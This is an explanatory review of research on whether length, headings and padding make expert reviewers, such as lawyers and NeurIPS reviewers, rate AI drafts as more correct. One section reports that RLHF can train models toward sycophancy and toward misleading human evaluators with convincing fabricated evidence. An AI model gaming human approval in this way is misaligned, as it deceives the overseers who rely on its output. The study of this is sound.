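# Length, structure and formatting as persuasion cues in expert review of AI output

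## When presentation, and not content, makes a draft look correct

Presentation cues are features of a text, such as length, headings, bullet lists, bold type and citations, that can vary while its content stays the same. Readers have long used them to estimate roughly how much care an author took. This worked fairly well for human authors, since someone who hands in twelve orderly pages with references has usually done some work. It works less well for AI models, which can produce headings and references for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Doctors, lawyers, auditors and other professionals now check AI drafts, and researchers want to know whether presentation cues make these reviewers think the drafts are more correct than they are.

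Suppose a lawyer asks a model when a client must give notice to leave an office. The lease ends on 31 December and requires written notice at least 90 days before that, so the last safe day is 2 October. Two versions of the model's draft both give 12 October. One is a plain paragraph of sixty words. The other runs to four hundred words under the headings Background, Analysis and Recommendation, with a bulleted timeline, the deadline in bold, and references to the lease clause and to two court decisions on a point that nobody disputes. Whichever version the lawyer reads, a client who waits until 12 October gives notice ten days late.

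The lawyer is an expert reviewer, someone trained in the subject who has to decide whether a draft is right before anybody relies on it. An audit manager does the same job with a working paper, an auditor's written record of the work and the reasons for a conclusion. A draft's perceived correctness is how correct the reviewer believes it to be, which can differ from how correct it is. If the lawyer would reject the short version but accept the long one with the same wrong date, presentation has raised the draft's perceived correctness.

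Presentation might make a draft look correct in several ways. Headings and lists may increase fluency, which is how easily a person reads or processes a text, and the lawyer may mistake easy reading for sound reasoning. There may also be a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality, such as tidiness, raises the ratings of others, including accuracy. And much of the long version is padding, added words that carry no new information, which takes time the lawyer could have spent counting days. But presentation could also help the lawyer catch the error. A bulleted timeline puts the two dates next to each other, where the slip may be easier to see, and a reference to the clause makes the 90 days quick to confirm. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

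### Why longer answers may deserve their higher ratings

The easiest evidence to collect is a correlation. Researchers ask people to rate a set of AI answers and check whether the longer ones score higher. A positive result proves little about the effect of length, because the longer answers may also be more complete, and this confound could explain their higher scores.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song et al., 2024) tried to separate the effects of length and information, using a late-2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge instead of people. The researchers measured the win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which the judge chooses a given source's answer. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But when the researchers pasted the same answer three times, tripling its length without adding information, its win rate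 dropped below 50%. They concluded that length raises win rates mainly through the information that comes with it. The numbers are of historical interest, because an old model is a poor substitute for a lawyer and threefold repetition is cruder than any padding a reviewer is likely to see. The distinction between extra words and extra information still applies to human judges.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. In 99.3% of the lawyers' paired comparisons, the answer with the higher intended quality was also the longer one, so always picking the longer answer would have been right 99.3% of the time. The lawyers picked the answer with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, but it is impossible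 to tell from that figure whether they were responding to quality or length.

Yang and colleagues then went back to 12 of the lawyers for 300 repeat comparisons. The researchers kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers rightly do not call this length bias, because the replacement was a new answer with room for more analysis and may have been better than the original. They estimate that about two thirds of the original preference for excellent answers is associated with length, but this assumes that rewriting changed nothing relevant except length, which is uncertain.

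### What a decisive test needs

To determine whether presentation alone makes a draft look correct, researchers would need to keep the content constant, randomly assign which presentation each reader sees, know which drafts are right, and have subject experts judge them.

It is hard to change a draft's presentation while keeping its content constant. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) points out that rewording an answer to lengthen it may also change its fluency or style, even if no information is added. Comparing separate answers of different lengths doesn't solve the problem, because they may also differ in quality. Citations are the hardest cue to separate from content, because a reference that supports its sentence is part of the content and gives the reviewer a way to check it, although a reference that nobody opens is closer to decoration. Some researchers have come close to varying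 length alone, for instance in a 2022 trial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that used padded peer reviews.

Random assignment helps keep differences between reviewers or writers from being mistaken for effects of presentation. Without it, the more patient reviewers might get the long drafts, or the long drafts might all come from the better model.

Researchers often put deliberate mistakes, called seeded errors, in a text so that they know what is wrong with it and can see who catches the mistakes. In a preference vote, a reader chooses the better of two answers, usually without knowing which model wrote them, and there is no known correct answer to compare the choice with. Readers who favor long answers in these votes may simply like them, without thinking they are more correct. Results from laypeople may also not carry over to lawyers, because a layperson who cannot check a legal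 deadline has little except presentation to go on.

Experiments that keep the content fixed and vary only a cue can be run with working professionals. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work that had been given an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so any teacher could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Teachers were randomly assigned to read that either a colleague or an AI system had given the 5. When the fair mark was 8, the teachers' own marks were 22% further from it under the AI label than under the colleague label. When it was 2, the label made no detectable difference. Because the experiment varied a label rather than a layout, it provides little evidence about headings or length. The same design could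 test layout, but it should also include some correct marks. Every mark the teachers saw was wrong, so the researchers could not learn whether the label also affected teachers' readiness to accept correct marks.

### Discrimination and leniency in one hundred drafts

An invented example shows why the correct drafts matter as much as the incorrect ones. A reviewer accepts or rejects each of 100 drafts, of which 80 are correct and 20 are incorrect. The same reviewer, with no memory of the first round, then reviews formatted versions of the same drafts.

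| | Plain versions | Formatted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong drafts accepted (of 20) | 6 | 9 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 83 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.16 | −0.58 |

Reviewers of the plain versions made 78 correct decisions, accepting 64 right drafts and rejecting 14 wrong ones. With the formatted versions they made 83, accepting 72 right drafts and rejecting 11 wrong ones. Formatting therefore improved accuracy somewhat, but the number of wrong drafts they accepted rose by half, from 6 to 9. A firm that tracked only its reviewers' accuracy would miss this increase in the mistakes reaching its clients.

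Two separate things sit inside that accuracy figure. Discrimination is how well a reviewer tells right drafts from wrong ones. Leniency is a reviewer's readiness to accept a draft, whether right or wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard method in experimental psychology, gives each its own number. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use these formulas in a study of AI advice:

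d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In the example, H is the share of right drafts that the reviewer accepts, and F is the share of wrong drafts she accepts. The function z converts a share to a position on the standard bell curve, so a half becomes 0, larger shares become positive and smaller ones negative. d′ is z(H) minus z(F), and c is the average of the two with its sign reversed. For the plain versions, H is 64/80 = 0.80 and F is 6/20 = 0.30. Their z-values are 0.842 and −0.524, so d′ = 1.37 and c = −0.16. For the formatted versions, H is 0.90 and F is 0.45. Their z-values are 1.282 and −0.126, so d′ = 1.41 and c = −0.58.

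A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer is guessing, and higher values mean better discrimination. A c of 0 means no leaning either way, and a negative c means a leaning towards "yes". (*Flowers in the Attic*, an experiment on seeing faces and flowers in visual noise, uses the same conventions.) So the reviewer's ability to tell good drafts from bad ones barely changed, but she became much more inclined to say "yes".

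Formatting raised accuracy only because most of the drafts were right. A reviewer who accepted all 100 unread would make 80 correct decisions, compared with 78 for reviewers who read the plain versions carefully. If only 40 of the 100 drafts were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, formatting would reduce the number of correct decisions from 74 to 69.

More leniency is not always a mistake. In the original batch, reviewers rejected 8 fewer right drafts and accepted 3 more wrong ones when the drafts were formatted, so the change is worthwhile if accepting a wrong draft is less than about 2.7 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. A missed lease deadline is surely more harmful than that. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which treats the checking of AI-assisted work as a detection task, states that the best threshold depends on how common errors are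 and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Headings affect neither, unless well-formatted drafts are right more often, in which case some extra trust in them would be reasonable.

Anyone comparing published figures should check how each study defines a "hit". *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines it as an error that the reviewer corrects, while the example above defines it as a correct draft that the reviewer accepts. Under the paper's definition, d′ for the plain versions stays at 1.37, but c changes sign to +0.16. Small numbers of errors also cause problems. If a reviewer accepts none of the 20 wrong drafts, F is 0 and z is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the count and one to the total, which makes F 0.5/21, or about 0.02. If the 6 and the 9 came from a real study with two separate groups of 20 wrong drafts, the gap would be only about one standard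 error, which chance could easily produce.

Benk and Miller found this kind of shift in real people when they asked 290 British adults whether a certain theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some participants got no help, while others saw recommendations that the researchers had generated in advance with GPT-4 and set to be right 70% of the time. Compared with participants who had no help, those who saw only a recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower, and those who also saw an explanation had one 0.34 lower, so they needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Neither accuracy nor d′, which measures how well people distinguish sets with the theme from sets without it, differed detectably between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but a similar criterion. The participants were laypeople solving word puzzles, and the study varied advice, not layout,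 so it offers only a hypothesis about expert review, which is that professional knowledge may improve discrimination but still leave reviewers susceptible to a bias towards "yes".

### How reviewers' errors get into the models

When a reviewer wrongly accepts a memo, one client suffers, but expert judgements can have wider effects when AI companies use them in training. People compare or grade a model's answers, and the company uses their judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. The company then adjusts the first model until its answers score higher. If the graders accept well-formatted errors too readily, the reward model can learn to overrate such answers, and training then rewards the first model for adding formatting, whether or not its answers become more accurate. Much of this grading is now professional work. In The Star's *The work of helping AI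 destroy work* (2026), Lora Kelley reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes a model's answers. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but their first theorem covers any bounded, measurable feature of an answer, such as the share of its lines that are bullet points. For a given prompt, training changes the average of a feature g by Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z, where r is the reward, β is the strength of the training, Cov is the covariance across the answers the model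 gave before training, and Z is a positive scaling factor. The feature therefore becomes more common exactly when it already tends to go with high reward, whether or not it has anything to do with being right. The theorem describes an idealised optimum that real training only approximates.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training widened the gap between human approval and correctness in small models that are now long out of date. In one experiment, they trained a version of Llama 2 to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model that imitated human evaluations. People given three minutes per question accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards, although its answers were hardly more often correct. Part of the change was in the arguments themselves, which had more convincing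 fabricated evidence and fewer contradictions, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of this kind of training than about the effects of length or layout.

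## Psychology experiments on ease of reading, length and expert knowledge

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people mistake ease of reading for truth. They had 229 undergraduates judge 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background, either in highly visible colours (blue and red) or in moderately visible ones (green, yellow and light blue). Students called the moderately visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones true more often. Colour was unrelated to whether a statement was true, so the easier colours seem to have made students more lenient, meaning more willing to answer "true".

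Colour is one of many things that affect fluency. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) also lists readable handwriting, print fonts, clear sound and familiar accents. The colour experiments did not test headings or lists.

The colour effect was also small, about 0.13 standard deviations. By comparison, repeating a statement raises its perceived truth by about half a standard deviation, according to a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments on the colour effect, testing both high contrast itself and an unexpected switch to it, which some psychologists think matters more. People read the high-contrast statements faster, as intended, but did not judge them true more often. After combining their results with the published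 studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

Skylark found a related wording effect in seven studies in 2021. People tended to judge "A is more than B" as truer than "B is less than A", although the two mean the same thing. Replications of this effect have also been mixed, according to FORRT's *Less is more?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Fluency probably has some influence on perceived truth, but these experiments give little reason to expect a large effect from layout alone.

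### When long words count against a text

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted to having complicated the language of an essay to make it sound more valid or intelligent. He then tested whether complicated language has that effect on readers.

In Oppenheimer's first experiment, 71 students each read an excerpt from an application to study English literature and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original. Others read a version in which he had replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest suitable synonym in the Microsoft Word thesaurus, or a middle version in which he had replaced every third such word. He combined each student's decision and confidence in it into a score from −7 to 7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67, the middle versions −0.17 and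 the most complicated versions −2.1.

An automatic thesaurus can produce clumsy prose, so the students may have been marking down bad writing. Oppenheimer therefore ran the procedure in reverse, replacing the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. The 85 students in that experiment rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 after reading the simplified version and 4.26 after the original. He also compared two translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Readers of the simpler one rated its author 0.9 points more intelligent when they knew it was Descartes and 0.7 points more intelligent when they did not. Knowing that Descartes was the author raised ratings about twice as much as simpler wording did.

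Two further experiments changed only the text's appearance. An italic novelty font lowered the rated intelligence of an essay's author from 4.50 to 4.04. But when Oppenheimer printed an essay on a printer that was running out of toner, the rating rose from 4.0 to 5.0. He attributes the rise to readers seeing why the page was hard to read and overcorrecting for it. If he is right, a presentation cue can lose or even reverse its effect once readers notice it and consider it irrelevant.

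The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's fame suggests. The main test in the first experiment corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, although the paper reports it as below 0.05. The correlation between complexity and rating is significant at the 0.05 level. The font result is significant only on a one-tailed test, and the toner experiment had 27 participants. Another limitation is that the students were judging authors, and a person can think an author is clever but still think the text is wrong.

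Oppenheimer doubted that his results would apply to experts, who find their own field's jargon easy to read and may take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider. His experiments are still a reason not to treat length as a single cue, because padding a text with extra plain sentences could easily have the opposite effect from padding it with longer words.

### Two routes to persuasion

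Fluency research explains how a text might feel right, but not when a reader would check whether it is. The best-known account of when readers check is the elaboration likelihood model, from Petty and Cacioppo's *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). Elaboration here means how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue. On the central route, readers examine the arguments and compare them with what they already know. On the peripheral route, they rely on something simpler, such as an expert's name or the number of arguments. These routes are the ends of a continuum, and most reading falls between them.

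Where a reader falls depends on motivation and ability. Motivation is higher when the issue affects her personally, when she is responsible for the outcome, or when she enjoys thinking hard (psychologists call this need for cognition). Ability depends on her knowledge of the topic, whether the text is understandable, and whether anything is distracting her. If either motivation or ability falls, cues have relatively more influence. A tax lawyer reading about a tax reform knows the topic well, but may still go by the minister's reputation if she has no reason to care about the reform.

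Petty and Cacioppo also argue that the same feature of a message can work in different ways. Extra length may bring better arguments, serve as a cue that the author has a lot to say, or change how closely people read.

Researchers usually separate these possibilities by varying both the quality of the arguments and a cue. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) used the expertise of a message's source as the cue. They found that argument quality was the main influence on people's attitudes when the issue was personally relevant, and that the source's expertise was the main influence when it was not.

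Petty and Cacioppo applied the same method to the number of arguments in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). They gave students three or nine arguments for compulsory final-year examinations, made the arguments strong or weak, and led some students to believe that the examinations could affect them personally. Students with nothing at stake agreed more after nine arguments than after three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students with something at stake agreed more after nine only when the arguments were strong. The unaffected students seem to have followed a rule that Petty and Cacioppo phrase as "the more arguments, the better". Pozharliev still cites that rule in a 2025 marketing paper, *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm-Generated Content Effectiveness*.

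The most relevant result is that unaffected readers gave credit for extra arguments without much regard to their quality. The experiment did not test padding, because nine arguments contain more information than three, even if some of it is poor.

### How well the two routes have held up

Other experiments on argument quantity have had mixed results. Chaiken (1980), who developed a similar theory, compared messages with six and two arguments and found that the number affected involved readers but not uninvolved ones. The theories can accommodate this, since involved readers may have been responding to the additional content, but it shows that the number of arguments reveals little by itself. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) found no significant effect of either the number of arguments (nine or three) or involvement. The researchers had created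 high involvement by letting some students vote on their final-exam questions, and they suspected that mentioning an exam had made everyone read carefully.

Radboud University's *The quality and quantity of arguments* describes a project, running from June 2026 to June 2029, that directly tests the familiar advice to give motivated readers strong arguments and less motivated readers many arguments. The classic study behind that advice "has hardly been replicated", according to the project's description. The researchers plan two exact replications, two approximate ones and a meta-analysis.

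Replication work is further along for a related prediction, that people who enjoy thinking (those high in "need for cognition") are more sensitive to argument quality than people who do not. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* summarises a test of this in Many Labs 3, a large replication project. Its 2,365 participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but need for cognition made no reliable difference to the size of that gap. Luttrell, Petty and Xu revised the procedure in 2017 and found the predicted difference. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* replicated their result with the revised procedure and 1,219 participants at nine sites, although the effect was much smaller. So the prediction may be right, but how much people enjoy thinking explains only a little of the variation in how well they notice bad arguments.

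The definitions of "strong" and "weak" are also a problem. Petty and Cacioppo call an argument strong if people who think about it have mostly favourable thoughts. The critic O'Keefe, quoted in *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), pointed out that this makes the theory hard to refute, because if careful readers don't prefer the strong arguments, researchers can conclude that the arguments were not really strong. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* adds that some of the weak arguments in these experiments described undesirable consequences, so they were really arguments for the other side. Rejecting an argument like that takes less expertise than finding a wrong date in a competent memo.

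Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reject the division into two routes. In their view, an expert's name and a detailed argument are both evidence, and people draw conclusions from both in the same way. Cues look like a separate, lazier route because experimenters have usually made cues short and simple and arguments long and difficult. The disagreement has limited relevance to reviewing, because both theories predict that a reader with little time or knowledge will rely on whatever evidence is easiest to use, which in a long document with many headings could well be the document's appearance.

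### Message length and prior knowledge

*Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) reports the experiment closest to the question of padding. Psychology students spent two minutes listing facts about preserving the environment and two minutes listing things they had done about it. The researchers used the total number of items listed to divide 120 students into low, medium and high knowledge groups. A week or two later, each student read an interview in which a biology student argued against preservation.

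The interview always contained three arguments. Strong arguments cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, while a weak one might cite the opinion of a friend's father. Each argument had a short version of roughly 70 to 85 words and a long version of about 160. The long versions were wordier and more detailed but gave essentially the same information. Students in a pretest rated the two versions similarly for strength and ease of understanding.

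The table gives the average results on 15-point scales, with the long version first in each pair. Higher numbers mean readers moved further towards the speaker's position, or considered the message more valid or the speaker more expert.

| Knowledge | Arguments | Persuasion (long / short) | Validity (long / short) | Speaker's expertise (long / short) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Strong | 4.92 / 3.59 | 10.61 / 10.42 | 10.73 / 10.74 |
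| Low | Weak | 5.86 / 4.21 | 6.84 / 5.95 | 8.29 / 8.36 |
| Medium | Strong | 4.65 / 4.08 | 10.81 / 11.06 | 11.63 / 10.88 |
| Medium | Weak | 3.46 / 3.63 | 5.30 / 5.53 | 8.26 / 7.97 |
| High | Strong | 4.01 / 3.95 | 11.05 / 9.50 | 11.67 / 10.08 |
| High | Weak | 2.93 / 2.76 | 6.34 / 5.17 | 9.13 / 6.30 |

Length persuaded the students who knew least, moving their opinions by about 1.5 points on average. It hardly affected those who knew most, who responded to argument quality instead. People usually cite the experiment for this result, as evidence that knowledge protects readers from length.

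Wood and colleagues' evidence that knowledge reduces the effect of length is weaker than it looks. Length had a significant effect only in the low-knowledge group, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p was between 0.10 and 0.17). The students also differed in knowledge before the experiment, and in a pretest those who knew more tended to feel more involved in the topic (a correlation of 0.51). The knowledgeable students may therefore have read more carefully because they cared more. Knowledge of a different topic predicted nothing, which suggests that they were not simply more diligent, but does not rule out that they were more interested in the environment. The message also contradicted what most of the students believed, and knowledgeable students were hard to persuade at all, especially with weak arguments, which left little room for length to have an effect.

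The results in the right-hand columns are less well known and more worrying. Students overall rated the speaker as more expert when the message was long, and the difference was just significant. It was largest among the students who knew most, who also rated the long messages as more valid. These patterns could easily be chance, because each cell had only 8 to 14 students, length had no significant overall effect on validity, and the knowledge groups did not differ significantly on either measure. But perceived validity is closer to perceived correctness than persuasion is, so the knowledgeable students' unchanged opinions don't show that length made no impression on them.

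### What experts do with irrelevant neuroscience and mathematics

Students who can list seven facts about the environment are not really experts. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg and colleagues, 2008) compared 48 experts with 81 novices and 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course. All read descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good explanation or a bad one that mostly restated the finding. Some explanations also included references to brain scans or brain regions that added nothing to the logic.

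Novices found the bad explanations considerably more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience, and so did the students, even after a term of teaching. The experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when these included the irrelevant material. They may have known that it explained nothing and lowered their ratings because it was there.

Adding neuroscience also made the explanations longer, so length was a confound. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins addressed this in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015). In their first study, 322 participants found explanations more satisfying when they were longer and, independently, when they contained neuroscience. In the second, people could usually choose the better of two explanations, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. In the same year, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that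 irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more attractive to students than irrelevant social science did. Together these studies make it unlikely that length explains the whole original effect. They also suggest that length itself affects lay readers, but they did not test whether it affects experts.

A postgraduate degree in the wrong subject may not stop readers from being impressed by technical material they cannot assess. In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts, one in anthropology and one in sociology. To one of the two he added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper, which was meaningless in its new context. Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher, including social scientists, whose training was closer to the subjects of the abstracts. He did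 not find this effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine, many of whom had probably seen enough equations not to be impressed by one.

In the most famous demonstration, which is also the least controlled, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor in 1973 to lecture on mathematical game theory in medical education as "Dr Myron L. Fox". His talk was charming and deliberately full of contradictions and invented words. Most of the 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and other educators who saw it live or on film rated it favourably. There was no comparison lecture with real content, and the audience had no particular knowledge of game theory, so it is hard to say what would have counted as being fooled. Peer and Babad replicated the study in 2014 with the original film and again got good ratings, but the students, when asked directly, did not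 think they had learned much. The 1973 questionnaire did not separate enjoying the lecture from believing it.

### Whether knowledge protects reviewers by itself

These experiments can be read as showing that knowledge protects reviewers, so that a qualified reviewer will not be swayed by length or ornament. The best evidence for this reading is Weisberg's experts, who resisted a cue that had worked on everyone else, even though little depended on their answers.

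The elaboration likelihood model makes a more cautious prediction, that knowledge helps only if the reviewer also has time and a reason to use it. Weisberg's results are compatible with this too, because the experts had been asked to judge the explanations, which gave them a reason to think, and had only a few sentences to read at a time. A reviewer with an hour to read a forty-page document may not have time to use what they know. Oppenheimer mentions work with Monin, then in preparation, that also supports the prediction. Under time pressure, people made allowances for a reading difficulty only when its cause was more obvious, while highly motivated people needed less of a hint.

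Motivation can also bias readers. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation, proposes that having a stake in an issue makes people read impartially only if they know little about it, because people who know a lot have more material with which to defend what they already think. Its two experiments gave this some support. A reviewer's knowledge could therefore protect her against a long argument for an unwelcome conclusion but do much less against a long argument for the conclusion she expected.

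The second prediction is more plausible, but mainly because the first relies so heavily on knowledge. The evidence on motivation comes largely from students, and the evidence on experts comes from people who were in no hurry. To test which prediction is right, researchers would also have to vary how much time specialists have and how serious the consequences of a mistake are for them. Professional reviewers usually have a reason to check, such as an audit manager who must answer for a detailed memo, but they often lack the time.

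## The NeurIPS 2022 experiment with padded peer reviews

Most of the psychology experiments on length used students as readers. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) tested experts at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. To help NeurIPS decide which papers to accept, reviewers write assessments of a paper's strengths and weaknesses, and meta-reviewers oversee the reviews of many papers. The researchers wanted to know how well these people can judge a review, partly because conferences give awards for good reviewing. As part of a larger survey, they ran a randomised trial to see whether padding alone makes a review look better.

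### How the trial worked

The researchers chose ten papers, picked one review of each at random and wrote a longer version of it by hand. The originals averaged 268 words and the padded versions 755. They padded the reviews by copying in the paper's abstract, repeating the review's own summary in later sections, turning the headings of the review form into introductory sentences, and writing out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers as prose.

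The preprint *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) includes two of the ten pairs in full. In one original, the reviewer introduces a criticism with two words, "Training efficiency". The padded version begins "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency" and then repeats the criticism almost word for word. In the other pair, a sentence copied from the abstract still refers to "our approach", as if the reviewer had written the paper. The padding is clumsy enough that an attentive reader had a fair chance of noticing it.

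The judges were 458 volunteers, 334 of them reviewers and 124 meta-reviewers, who had worked on other papers at the conference. The researchers gave each judge one paper close to the judge's own research and one review of it, randomly choosing either the original review or the padded version. None of the judges had seen the original, and the researchers did not tell them that the trial was about length. They rated the review's overall quality from 1 to 7, then rated it on four criteria using five-point scales.

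### What tau measures

The main result is a statistic called τ (tau), the chance that a padded review gets a higher rating than the original. For each paper, the researchers paired every rating of the padded version with every rating of the original. A pair counts as 1 if the padded version has the higher rating, as one half if the ratings are equal, and as 0 otherwise. τ is the average over all pairs for all ten papers:

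τ = Σₚ Σₛ Σₗ [ I(l > s) + ½ I(l = s) ] / Σₚ |Lₚ| |Sₚ|

Here s and l are ratings of the short and long versions of the review of paper p. Sₚ and Lₚ are the sets of those ratings, |Sₚ| and |Lₚ| are their sizes, and I is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Suppose two judges gave a padded review 5 and 4, and two others gave the original 4 and 3. The padded version has the higher rating in three of the four pairs and ties in the other, so τ is 3.5/4, or 0.875. If padding had no effect, τ would be 0.5. Unlike the win rate in a preference vote, τ is calculated from pairs of ratings that always come from different people, and nobody compares the two versions directly.

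| Rating | Judges | τ (95% interval) | Mean gain from padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7-point scale) | All 458 | 0.64 (0.60–0.69) | 0.56 |
| Overall quality | 334 reviewers | 0.65 (0.59–0.71) | 0.58 |
| Overall quality | 124 meta-reviewers | 0.61 (0.52–0.71) | 0.39 |
| Coverage (5-point scale) | All 458 | 0.71 (0.66–0.76) | 0.83 |
| Constructiveness (5-point scale) | All 458 | 0.60 (0.55–0.64) | 0.37 |
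| Substantiation (5-point scale) | All 458 | 0.59 (0.54–0.64) | 0.31 |
| Understanding (5-point scale) | All 458 | 0.57 (0.53–0.62) | 0.25 |

Padding raised the average overall rating from 3.73 to 4.29. The form labels 3 as "fair" and 4 as "good", so the average went from slightly below good to slightly above it. The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

Goldberg and colleagues also fitted a model to thousands of ratings of ordinary, unpadded reviews, to separate differences between reviews from differences between judges. They estimated the variance in quality between reviews at 0.581, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.76 points. Padding therefore raised scores by roughly three quarters of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average review above about three quarters of the others. The comparison is rough, because the model treats whatever judges agree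 on as quality, and that could include a shared liking for length.

The average gain from padding was smaller among meta-reviewers, who read other people's reviews critically as a large part of their job. But there were only 124 of them and the intervals overlap almost completely, so the trial doesn't show whether that experience gives any protection.

The narrow intervals can also mislead, because the researchers calculated them by repeatedly resampling the judges while keeping the same ten reviews. The intervals show how much the result might vary with other judges, but not with other reviews or another style of padding.

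### Whether the padded reviews looked more correct

Coverage rose the most, and that rise is the easiest to justify. On the form, judges assess whether a review comments adequately on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution. The padded versions include sentences that restate the reviewer's multiple-choice answers about all three, so a judge would find more comments on these points, although the original already contained the same answers.

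The criteria closest to perceived correctness are understanding and substantiation. A reviewer who has misunderstood a paper is unlikely to be right about it, so a judge who gives a high score for understanding probably also trusts the criticisms more. The copied abstract describes the paper accurately and in detail, so a judge who did not recognise it could reasonably take it as a sign that the reviewer had understood the paper. Some of the 0.25-point rise may therefore come from sensible inferences based on misleading evidence.

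The 0.31-point rise in the substantiation score is harder to justify, because padding gave the arguments no new evidence or reasons. Judges were instructed on the form to consider whether the review's objective arguments are grounded in the paper "and are correct", and whether its subjective arguments come with reasons. The rise is probably the trial's most important result for anyone who relies on experts to check drafts. However, it measures perceived correctness only indirectly, because a judge could have raised the score for either correctness or support.

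Scores rose on all four criteria, so asking about separate qualities did not make judges ignore length. This could be a halo effect, in which an impression of effort raises every score, but there are other possible reasons. The form lists the overall score first, so judges may have chosen that and then adjusted the rest to match. The padding also added signposts and softening phrases such as "in my opinion", which may have raised the constructiveness score because its definition includes politeness. Criteria that ask about specific facts may work better than these broad ones.

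### How far the result applies to AI drafts

The researchers did not plant errors in the reviews or establish which criticisms were right. The trial therefore measures how highly experts rated the reviews, and cannot show whether padding makes experts accept more false claims or changes how well they tell true claims from false ones. Such ratings can still reflect a review's quality. In a 1998 study that Goldberg and colleagues cite, researchers sent reviewers an invented medical manuscript with known flaws, and editors tended to give higher ratings to the reviewers who reported more of them. Experts can apparently recognise a better review and still rate a review higher for being padded.

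The judges also had little reason to be careful. They were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment, and nothing depended on their ratings. They had the paper but had not reviewed it, so checking a criticism would have taken real work. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that people might put in more effort if their ratings had consequences, and the elaboration likelihood model predicts the same.

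Finally, people wrote both the reviews and the padding before ChatGPT came out. A model's padding would probably be smoother and harder to spot, which could make it more effective. But readers in 2026 have seen a lot of wordy AI text and may have learned to discount it. The trial can't show which effect is larger.

### The AI reviews at AAAI-26

Goldberg and colleagues warned that length could also distort studies in which people rate AI-written reviews, because a model that adds filler might get high ratings for it. This concern applies to the pilot at AAAI-26, an AI conference whose review process ran from August to November 2025. A system built on GPT-5 wrote one review, clearly labelled as AI-generated, for each of 22,977 papers, in addition to the human reviews.

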